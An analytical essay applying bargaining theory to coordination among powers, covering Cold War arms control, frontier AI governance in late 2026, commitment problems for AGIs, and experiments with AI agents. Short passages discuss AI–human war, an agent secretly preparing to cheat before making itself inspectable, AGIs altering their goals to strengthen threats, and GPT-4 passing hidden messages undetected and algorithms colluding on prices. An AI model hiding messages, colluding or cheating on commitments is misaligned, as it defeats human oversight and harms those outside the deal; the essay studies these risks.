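Many agreements have inspectors to check compliance but no one to enforce it. An agent's incentive to cheat depends on how long it can gain before the others respond and how much their response will harm it.

Suppose a cheat gains *g* each month until the others notice and respond, which takes *T* months, and then loses *c* from their response. Cheating is worthwhile if *gT* is greater than *c*. With invented values of 1 for *g* and 12 for *c*, cheating is worthwhile if the others take fifteen months to respond, but not if they take nine. As in the yearly arms race, no penalty deters a cheat that can win permanently before the others respond. Yearly inspections might therefore be enough for a treaty on warships, which take years to build, but useless for a weapon that a state can finish in six months.

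Once each issue has a level, the analyst can apply the entry tests to the whole world. A world counts as having enforced agreements only if it has them on all of its most dangerous issues, because a power that is safe from missiles could still be destroyed by a plague. Informal restraint requires a real limit on only one dangerous issue. That makes the category wide, so the analyst should always report the weakest issue along with the overall level.

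### The Cold War

The Cold War lasted more than forty years, so the analyst has to choose a date. In 1975, the main arms-control treaties of the early 1970s were in force. The United States and the Soviet Union were clearly top-level agents, as was China, which had nuclear weapons and had broken with Moscow. France probably qualified too. Czechoslovakia did not, because Soviet-led troops had ended its reforms by force in 1968.

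The table covers relations between the two superpowers.

| Issue | Who checked | What kept it in place | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Each side's warning systems | Fear of retaliation | Unaligned competitors |
| National missile defence | Each side, by satellite | Fear of a new arms race | Informal restraint |
| Biological weapons | Nobody | Very little | Unaligned competitors |
| Eradicating smallpox | Health workers | Both sides wanted it | Nothing to enforce |

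Neither power had bound itself to hold back if it found a safe way to launch a nuclear attack, which is why the grade for nuclear attack is not higher. Retaliation would have deterred an attack even in the last year of the relationship, as an enforced agreement does, but each power got that deterrence by acting separately.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 went further. Each power gave up a nationwide defence against missiles, which left most of its own cities open to retaliation. Each could watch the other by satellite, and both had promised not to obstruct the satellites' monitoring. A nationwide defence also takes years to build, so the other side would have had time to respond to a violation.

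In 1983, American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government didn't admit the breach until 1989. Verification had worked, but nobody could compel the Soviet Union to take the radar down. The prospect of a new arms race kept both sides in the treaty, so the agreement counts as informal restraint even though both signed it.

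The convention against biological weapons came into force in 1975 without inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, and Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, later said that it had turned smallpox into a weapon. The same government had donated large amounts of vaccine to the campaign to eradicate the disease. An analyst who graded "disease" as one issue would have missed the contrast between Soviet cooperation on eradication and the secret weapons programme.

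The United Nations hardly raised the level of coordination. Bostrom calls it and the League of Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto enforcement against itself. The Council was able to support the defence of South Korea in 1950 because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

Overall, 1975 rates as informal restraint, with nuclear attack and biological weapons as the weakest issues. The level was probably one step lower in 1962, because an unwritten pause in nuclear testing had collapsed the year before and no treaty limited the superpowers' arsenals. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles greatly improved checking by letting each side's inspectors into the other's missile sites, but it created no enforcer, so the level stayed the same as in 1975.

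### Frontier AI in late 2026

The second case is the development of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, from September to early December 2026. The American companies that build them are not top-level agents, because the US government can bind companies without their consent. It did so on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, which American chip makers must follow. A domain limited to American companies therefore has one enforced order, under a government that has mostly chosen not to slow them down. If the domain is the whole world, the United States and China are both top-level agents.

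Whether the United States is one agent depends on the issue. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in the cabinet, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line. Bessent later said all officials were committed to following President Trump's instructions. If so, the administration acts as one agent on chip exports. But the president can't order Congress to pass a law to slow AI down, so the United States may not act as one agent on that issue.

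| Arrangement | Does anyone check it? | Does anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' calls to slow down | No | No |
| White House accord | Evaluators, with no common method | No |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | They are the check | They can publish, but nothing suggests they can stop a model |
| US–China incident channel | Not yet in operation | No |
| Human control of military AI | No known method | No |

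**Calls to slow down.** On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was published on 30 November and describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that there were no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks between the two essays. Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complies.

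His proposals would supply an enforcer, since they include mandatory risk assessments, independent auditors with employee-like access and government power to block a model. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors. Laws based on these proposals would bind companies under American jurisdiction. For China, he proposes export controls and better protection against theft, which could slow the country down but don't involve any agreement with it. Even if Congress passed everything he asks for, the level of coordination between the two countries would stay the same.

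Congress has passed none of it so far. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because small companies can't absorb its fixed costs the way large ones can. Representative Greg Casar finds it too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

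The companies may not even be legally free to agree to slow down. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged illegal agreement to do so. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, courts can punish these companies for slowing down together, even though racing is not yet illegal.

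Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with safety or security by January. This is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't count as informal restraint, because Anthropic didn't make it conditional on what its rivals do. Amodei still hopes rivals will copy good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

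On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary AI accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside evaluator and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

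A more basic limit is that the accord includes no agreement on the pace of development. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company could comply fully and still develop new models as fast as it liked.

**Outside assessors.** OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The arrangement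 is still the strongest check in the table, though it covers one company for a limited time.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They did not say when the channel would open, which incidents they would report through it or what each side would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

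A channel can also close when it is most needed. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* adds that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but then made little use of it.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, again in Shenzhen in November and announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details. Bessent then said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in 2024 about the decision to fire nuclear weapons. No written statement from the talks mentions the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained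 how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major.

Governments could be strongly tempted to break this understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and waiting for a human gives up some of that speed. A breach would also be hard to detect, because a satellite that can find a radar in Siberia can't show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before approving it.

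On the evidence up to early December 2026, the United States and China are unaligned competitors in frontier AI. This grade covers only that domain, and some of the arrangements are too new to judge. An analyst would have good reason to raise the grade if either government used the incident channel to report an accident it could have hidden.

### Common mistakes

Probably the most common mistake is to treat a declaration as coordination. An analyst can check for this by asking what anyone would do differently if nobody had made the declaration. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports his statement that the understanding won't change the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. The understanding might still change how their armies use AI, but it would be wrong to cite it as evidence of a slower race.

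Analysts also treat a dominant power as if it had one will. They usually discover the mistake through a series of surprises, such as a policy that reverses when one minister leaves. A better test is to look for an order that part of the government resisted and see who won.

Peace can be misleading too, because two powers may leave each other alone out of fear, lack of interest or agreement. The difference shows when circumstances change. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and a new arms race seemed much less likely. This suggests the treaty had depended on fear of such a race.

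## Conflict between powerful agents that can bargain

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two powers that can talk should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. Powers still fight, sometimes because their leaders are irrational and sometimes because the leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepted both explanations but asked why rational leaders who took all the losses into account might still fight. His answer helps show which wars an agreement could prevent.

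### Why a deal usually exists

Two powers, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. This example uses Fearon's method with invented numbers.

- A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war.
- B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from war.

Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. Its width is 20, the combined cost of the war. If the prize were worth 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, the range would run from 590 to 610. That is only 2 percent of the prize, so a much smaller problem could prevent a deal.

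Fearon proved that such a range exists if both sides know that there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes to gamble with the prize, and they can divide the prize as finely as they want.

The result is a problem for the common view that states fight because no authority stops them, because no authority stops them from making a deal either. A full explanation has to include why they fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. Fearon found two good answers, which are private information and the inability to commit. He considered a third, a prize that can't be divided, but thought it less convincing.

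### Private information

The bargaining range can disappear if the powers disagree about who would win. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B, which doesn't know about the weapon, puts A's chance at 0.5. A now wants at least 70 and B at least 40, a total of 110 when there is only 100 to divide. With these costs, no deal is possible once A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than 0.2.

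A could try to close the gap by revealing the weapon, but it may have good reasons not to. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff expected an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Almost all historians who have studied the case think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and to prove them Japan would have had to explain its war plan, making the plan less likely to work.

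Powers can also hide how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning a war is 0.6 but not how much B would lose by fighting. A tough B would lose 10 and accept a share of 30, while a weak B would lose 30 and accept a share of 10. A makes one final demand. If it demands 70, both types accept. If it demands 90, a weak B accepts but a tough B fights, and war is worth 50 to A. If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.7, demanding 90 brings it 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 on average. That is more than the 70 it would get from the lower demand, so A does better by demanding 90, despite a 30 percent risk of war.

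B can't remove this risk by announcing that it is tough, because a weak B would make the same announcement. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The German government had expected "some blustering" from Russia and took little notice. A warning is more convincing if a weak power would be afraid to give it. States sometimes mobilise their armies for this reason, but mobilisation is convincing largely because it makes war more likely.

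When there are many powers, a concession to one also gives information to the others. Fearon suggests that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to become known as hard to subdue, with Finland and the Chechens as possible examples. Fighting such a war can be sensible for the state even if the disputed prize is worth very little.

How often secret strength causes wars is uncertain. If it often did, leaders should sometimes see an opponent stand firm and conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He thought disagreements about strength might come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secrets.

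Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war started is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a planner can use Fearon's theory to judge which situations are dangerous, but not to predict which crisis will end in war.

### Promises that a stronger power would break

A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the two powers will divide the prize only once, after the rise. War will then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to A, so A will accept no less than 80, and B can expect at most 20. War today is worth 30 to B, so B attacks now.

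A would like to prevent war by promising B 35, which would leave A with 65, more than the 50 it expects from war today. But once A is stronger, it could get at least 80, so B has no reason to believe the promise. With these costs of war, B prefers to fight now whenever A's chance of winning will rise by more than 0.2.

B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by A. Fearon stresses this because people often describe such preventive wars as a response to a future attack. If A could limit its growth so that its chance of winning stayed below 0.8, B could hope for more than 30 later and might prefer to wait. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and Fearon thinks this custom may have helped prevent war in the same way.

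Real powers usually divide things more than once, so A can also offer something today. Suppose there is a new prize every year, and both powers value each year's prize 10 percent less than the one before. All the prizes together are worth ten times this year's. If the winner of a war takes every prize, B has a 0.4 chance of winning, and B loses the equivalent of this year's prize by fighting, then war today is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 of this year's prizes to B. The most A can offer today is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. If A's chance of winning then rises to 0.9, B will have too little bargaining power to get any of the later prizes, so it still prefers war today. If A's chance rises only to 0.65, B can get a quarter of each later prize. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 to B, so A can prevent war with a large concession today.

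Sometimes the thing two sides are bargaining over is a source of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought he would use the islands to demand more. The two countries fought a destructive war that both clearly wanted to avoid, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a credible promise of restraint may have contributed.

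A first-strike advantage causes a related problem. If A wins with probability 0.7 when it attacks and 0.5 when B attacks, A needs at least 60 to accept peace, and B needs at least 40. Only a 60–40 split satisfies both, and with a larger advantage no split would. Meeting again doesn't help, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it mainly makes other problems worse by leaving less room for a deal.

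*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that they create a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war, mainly because of the commitment problem. In Fearon's terms this is preventive war, since the state attacks because it expects to become weaker. If superintelligence would make A certain to win, B could expect at most 10 afterwards, compared with 30 from war today. But if each side would lose 40 by fighting, as nuclear powers might, war today is worth nothing to B, and waiting is at least as good.

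The same causes could lead to war between humans and AI systems. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and such a war would have no precedent, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. AI capabilities also grow as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, so a system that offered humans a fair deal today might be unable to show that it would keep the deal once it was stronger.

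Humans could also suffer in a war between other agents. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that several superintelligent systems might fight each other in a long, indecisive war, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". It also suggests that humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

### A prize that nobody can divide

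Now suppose the prize is a throne, which only one candidate can hold. If A gets it, B gets nothing and prefers war, which is worth 30 to B. If B gets it, A gets nothing and prefers war, which is worth 50 to A. Neither peaceful outcome is acceptable to both.

A payment can solve this if A takes the throne and pays B between 30 and 50. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba before he went to war over it. A lottery can also work. Here, any lottery that gives A a 50 to 70 percent chance of the throne is better for both than war. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

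Because such solutions are usually possible in principle, Fearon thinks few prizes are truly indivisible. More often, domestic politics prevents a compromise. Nationalism, for example, has made it much harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth century.

A lottery also needs some enforcement. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, but war is still worth 30 to it, so it may fight anyway. Unless something makes the loser accept the result, an indivisible prize creates another commitment problem.

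### Would more capable agents avoid these wars?

Very capable AI systems might be able to prove what they know and bind themselves to promises in ways that governments can't. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton examines whether these abilities would be enough for artificial general intelligences (AGIs) to avoid costly conflict. Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would prefer, and assumes that each agent chooses whatever serves its goals best on average.

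A war that looks wasteful to humans may not be wasteful given the goals of the agents who fight it. Spite is a simple example. Suppose A and B each subtract from their own payoff a fraction *s* of whatever the other gets. When *s* is 0.5, the bargaining range shrinks from 20 to about 7. When *s* is 1, only one division satisfies both, and when *s* is higher, none does. If only one of them is spiteful, a deal always exists. For example, if it is A, B will still accept 30, which is what it expects from war, and A would rather take the other 70 peacefully than get 50 by fighting.

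If the agents do see conflict as bad for them, they have a reason to avoid it, and better ways to share information and make binding commitments could help. Japan might have shown Russia its war plan if Russia could first have bound itself not to use the information. A rising power that could bind itself to give B 35 later would not need to fear a preventive war. Agents who could reveal everything relevant and bind themselves to anything would therefore avoid most of the wars described so far.

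The series describes two obstacles to using such tools. Adopting them early in a race between AI systems could be risky, for instance because an agent that lets others inspect it may also reveal its weak points. Proving what a complicated system knows or will do may also take too much computation.

Two causes of conflict would remain even with perfect tools. One is a preference for conflict, such as spite. The other is miscoordination, in which agents make incompatible choices although they could have agreed. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, have no secrets, and both want a fair division. War would destroy 20, leaving A with 50 and B with 30. A thinks the division should be proportional to what each would get from war, so it binds itself to demand 62.5. B thinks they should split the 20 saved by peace equally, so it binds itself to demand 40. The demands exceed the total by 2.5, so A and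 B go to war and lose 20, and their ability to bind themselves has made the outcome worse.

A partial solution is to agree in advance on a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes theoretical work in which agents instruct their representatives to pursue goals other than the agents' own, in a way that guarantees that nobody ends up worse off. In the example, A and B could tell their representatives to treat a lottery with a 60 percent chance for A as they would treat a war. The representatives would bargain as before, but if the talks broke down, the lottery would replace the war and both powers would be 10 better off because they avoided its damage. As with the throne, this requires something that makes the loser accept the result.

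Building AI systems that try to do what their overseers want would not necessarily prevent conflict either. The overseers may have opposing interests, and the systems may misunderstand what their overseers want. A system could also be permanently stuck with a design that prevents it from making binding deals. The series tentatively recommends technical research on bargaining, so that AI systems don't lock in disastrous decisions on behalf of people who would have objected, and on where preferences for conflict come from.

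### Ways to make a promise credible

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä looks for ways AI systems could make commitments that others believe. She wants a method that works for many kinds of commitment, doesn't depend on one AI design and doesn't take too many resources. None of her candidates clearly meets all three conditions.

| Method | How it could work | Main weakness |
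|---|---|---|
| Readable minds | Agents inspect each other's code or goals | AI systems may be too messy to read |
| Arbitrator | A far more capable system checks whether agents mean what they promise | It may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | Agents that don't trust each other use a partner whom both trust | The right links may not exist |
| Automatic device | A simple machine carries out the promise | It can't handle complex deals and may act by mistake |
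| Delegation | An agent sends a representative with different goals | Others may be unable to read the representative either |
| Reputation | A cheat loses future partners | An agent may behave well until the stakes are high enough |

Powers that can read each other's decision procedures can sustain mutual restraint without repetition or punishment. In the arms race where mutual restraint gives each power 5 and mutual arming gives each 2, suppose each power lets a program decide for it, and each program can read the other. The program chooses restraint if the other program is identical and arms if it isn't. If both powers use this program, both get 5. A power that changes its program to cheat faces an armed opponent and gets at most 2, so neither wants to change.

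It would be much harder for real AI systems to check each other, because developers currently build them by training large networks, not by writing down principles that another system could check. Leskelä suggests that humans might be better at judging each other's honesty than independently trained AI systems would be, because humans share an evolutionary history. An agent could also secretly change something in its surroundings that will help it cheat later, and only then make itself perfectly readable.

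An arbitrator avoids some of these problems by having far more computing power than the agents it checks. It only verifies intentions and doesn't punish anyone, so agents might accept it even if they would reject a government. But Leskelä isn't sure how much more capable it would have to be. Researchers have billions of neurons in their own brains, but after years of trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, they still didn't understand most of its nervous system. The arbitrator would probably also have to look at each agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

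Reputation works better for small promises than for large ones. In the repeated version of the same arms race, if the chance that the game continues each year is 0.8, a cheat gains 2 at once but loses 12 on average in later years. If the stakes are ten times higher in one year only, a cheat that year gains 20 and still loses 12. A power might keep its promises for decades and then break the most important one, so a long record of keeping small promises is not a reliable guide to whether it will keep a large one.

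### Threats and races to commit

Commitment also makes threats more effective. Suppose A threatens to destroy something that B values at 40 unless B pays 25, and A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. Normally B could ignore the threat, because A would gain nothing by acting after B refused. If A can bind itself to act, B does better by paying.

Some targets will refuse anyway, perhaps because they have bound themselves never to pay or because they don't believe the threat. A gains 25 from each target that pays and loses 5 on each that refuses, so making threats is profitable if more than one target in six pays. If half of them pay, A earns an average of 10 per threat, but it also carries out half of its threats, each of which destroys 45 in total. A world with reliable commitments could therefore contain a lot of destruction that nobody wanted for its own sake.

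Leskelä argues, as a reason for hope, that complicated methods of verification would favour cooperation over threats. Two agents who want to cooperate will both help to verify their promises, but the target of a threat has no reason to help and may do better by refusing to listen. A kidnapper, for example, can't get a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Crude automatic devices are an exception because they are easy to understand and well suited to destruction.

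During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built such a device, the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled the country's leaders. As Leskelä points out, the Soviet Union hardly told outsiders about it, and a device that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Automatic systems can also be wrong. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

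An agent might also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI could have reason to modify its own goals in order to promise, threaten or resist blackmail more effectively. For example, an agent that values revenge doesn't need a commitment device to make it retaliate. This would work only if others could see at least part of the agent's goals. It would then be harder to distinguish commitment problems from preferences for conflict, because an agent could adopt a preference for conflict to improve its bargaining position.

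The first power to bind itself to a demand can often get the better deal, so powers may race to do so. In the original dispute, peace saves 20 compared with war. Suppose A and B choose at the same time whether to rush. If neither rushes, each gets 10. If only one rushes, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. If both rush, their demands clash, they fight, and neither saves anything.

Rushing is better if the other waits (16 instead of 10), and waiting is better if the other rushes (4 instead of 0). In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each rushes with probability 0.6. Both rush in 36 percent of disputes, which then end in war, and each power saves only 6.4 on average instead of the 10 it would save if both waited. The powers could reduce the danger by making their commitments conditional, for example by promising to hold out for 16 only if the other side hasn't already committed. For this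 to work, they must see each other's commitments in time.

### Experiments with AI agents

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

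To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two models had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The specialised models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, and each had learned a reasonable rule.

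Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models that had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models escalated in some way, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options.

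Experience does not necessarily make agents more cooperative. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that language models became more aggressive in a negotiation game after repeated play and criticism of their performance. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated game in which cooperation benefits everyone but each agent is tempted to be selfish, and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often stayed below 60 percent. Agents' dispositions therefore seem to matter as well as their abilities.

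Collusion has already appeared outside the laboratory. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two competing stations both used them, profit margins rose by 28 percent, and the researchers concluded that the algorithms had probably learned to keep prices high. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5.

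These models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also didn't test the most important question for Clifton's analysis, which is whether agents that can reliably prove facts and make binding commitments would still end up in damaging conflict. Still, the results on collusion suggest that an agreement that raises the coordination level among powerful AI systems may be bad for everyone outside it.

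### What remains at the middle levels

Enforced agreements can solve the commitment problem between A and B in two ways. An enforcer could punish any power that attacks. A penalty above 30 would make war worse for B than getting nothing, so B would stay at peace but have to accept whatever A later chose to give it. Or the enforcer could hold A to its promise of 35, which would leave both better off than a war. A rising power will probably prefer a ban on attacks, while a declining power will want a guaranteed share.

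The table applies the arguments above to the two levels at which independent powers have some arrangement with each other.

| Cause of conflict | Under enforced agreements | Under informal restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Inspections reduce it on the matters they cover | Mostly remains |
| Shifts in power | Guaranteed shares or penalties can prevent war | Large shifts remain dangerous |
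| First-strike advantage | Remains if an attacker can win before anyone responds | Remains |
| Indivisible prize | The powers can use a lottery or a payment | The loser may refuse to accept the result |
| Incompatible demands | Remain, though a court can propose one division | Remain |
| Preferences for conflict | Penalties can deter some of it | Remain |

Enforcement also has limits. If A is becoming strong enough to ignore the inspectors, B will again doubt A's promises and may attack while the inspectors can still constrain A. New questions that no agreement covers, such as who may mine the Moon, can also bring back all the problems of bargaining without an enforcer.

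Informal restraint works best in small, frequent disputes where each side can see what the other does. It can stop two powers from harassing each other's ships, because each expects to meet the other again soon. It is much less effective at preventing a change that would settle the whole rivalry, and it does little to stop secret efforts such as the Soviet biological weapons programme.

At any of these levels, powers may also form blocs, which turn many small conflicts into a few large ones. Suppose there are ten states, and each pair has a 1 percent chance of going to war each year. There are 45 pairs, so on average 0.45 wars start each year and involve 0.9 states. Now suppose the states form two blocs of five, members of the same bloc never fight each other, and any war between the blocs involves all ten states. If each of the 25 pairs on opposite sides still has a 1 percent chance of starting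 a war, the chance of a general war is about 22 percent a year, and the average number of states that enter a war each year rises from 0.9 to 2.2.

The blocs reduce this average only if they bring the yearly chance of a general war below 9 percent. They might, because a state will be more careful about attacking a member of a powerful alliance. But the average doesn't account for recovery, which matters a lot over the long term. The world can recover more easily from a series of small wars than from one war that involves everyone.

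Blocs can also add to private information, because an opponent has to guess which members would fight. In 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking directly what Britain would do, partly because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. He also pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. By then, Austria and Germany had taken steps that made backing down harder.

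## Competition among many agents with no common rules

When many agents compete and no agreement binds them, the world can get much worse even if no one decides to start a war. Competition selects among these agents as it does among animals and plants. Those that spend a slightly larger share of their resources on growth slowly come to hold most of the total, and whatever the others cared about becomes rare.

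Assadi uses the spread of farming as his historical example. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers, who gradually had to move, die or start farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to agree across continents to remain hunter-gatherers, even if most would have preferred to.

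### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose a lineage, meaning an agent and all its descendants or copies, holds 1 percent of the world's resources and grows by 2.0 percent a year. Everyone else grows by 1.9 percent, because they spend a little more on music, or on caring for the old. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the lineage's starting share, *g* its growth rate and *h* everyone else's, the time it takes to reach half of all resources is

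years = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)).

If a lineage starts with 1 percent of all resources and grows 2.0 percent a year while the others grow 1.9 percent, it reaches half of all resources in ln 99 divided by ln(1.020/1.019), or about 4,700 years. After another 4,700 years, it holds 99 percent. A lineage that starts with one millionth of all resources takes about 14,100 years to reach half, only three times as long.

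Nobody in this example steals anything, and the slower lineages end up far richer than they began. But 4,700 years of growth at these rates would multiply total resources by more than 10³⁸, so growth has to stop long before then. The takeover can continue afterwards if resources keep changing hands, because the formula depends only on how fast the lineages grow relative to each other. For instance, farms might fail and the fastest-growing lineage might take over more than its share of them. If every lineage can hold on to what it has, the shares stop changing when growth stops.

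The speed of selection also depends on how quickly agents reproduce. With a 5 percent advantage per generation, a lineage grows from 1 percent of the population to half in about 94 generations. This takes roughly 2,400 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, and about three months for a computer program that copies itself every day.

People today see few signs of this process, but Assadi gives two reasons why recent experience may mislead them. Most people now live far above subsistence, so they can keep habits that don't help them compete. Technology also changes so fast that the conditions favouring a practice disappear before it can displace its rivals. Both the wealth and the rapid change could end. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, wealth per person must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then bring incomes back down to subsistence,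 a condition economists call *Malthusian*, after Thomas Malthus. If technology also stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have time to displace the others.

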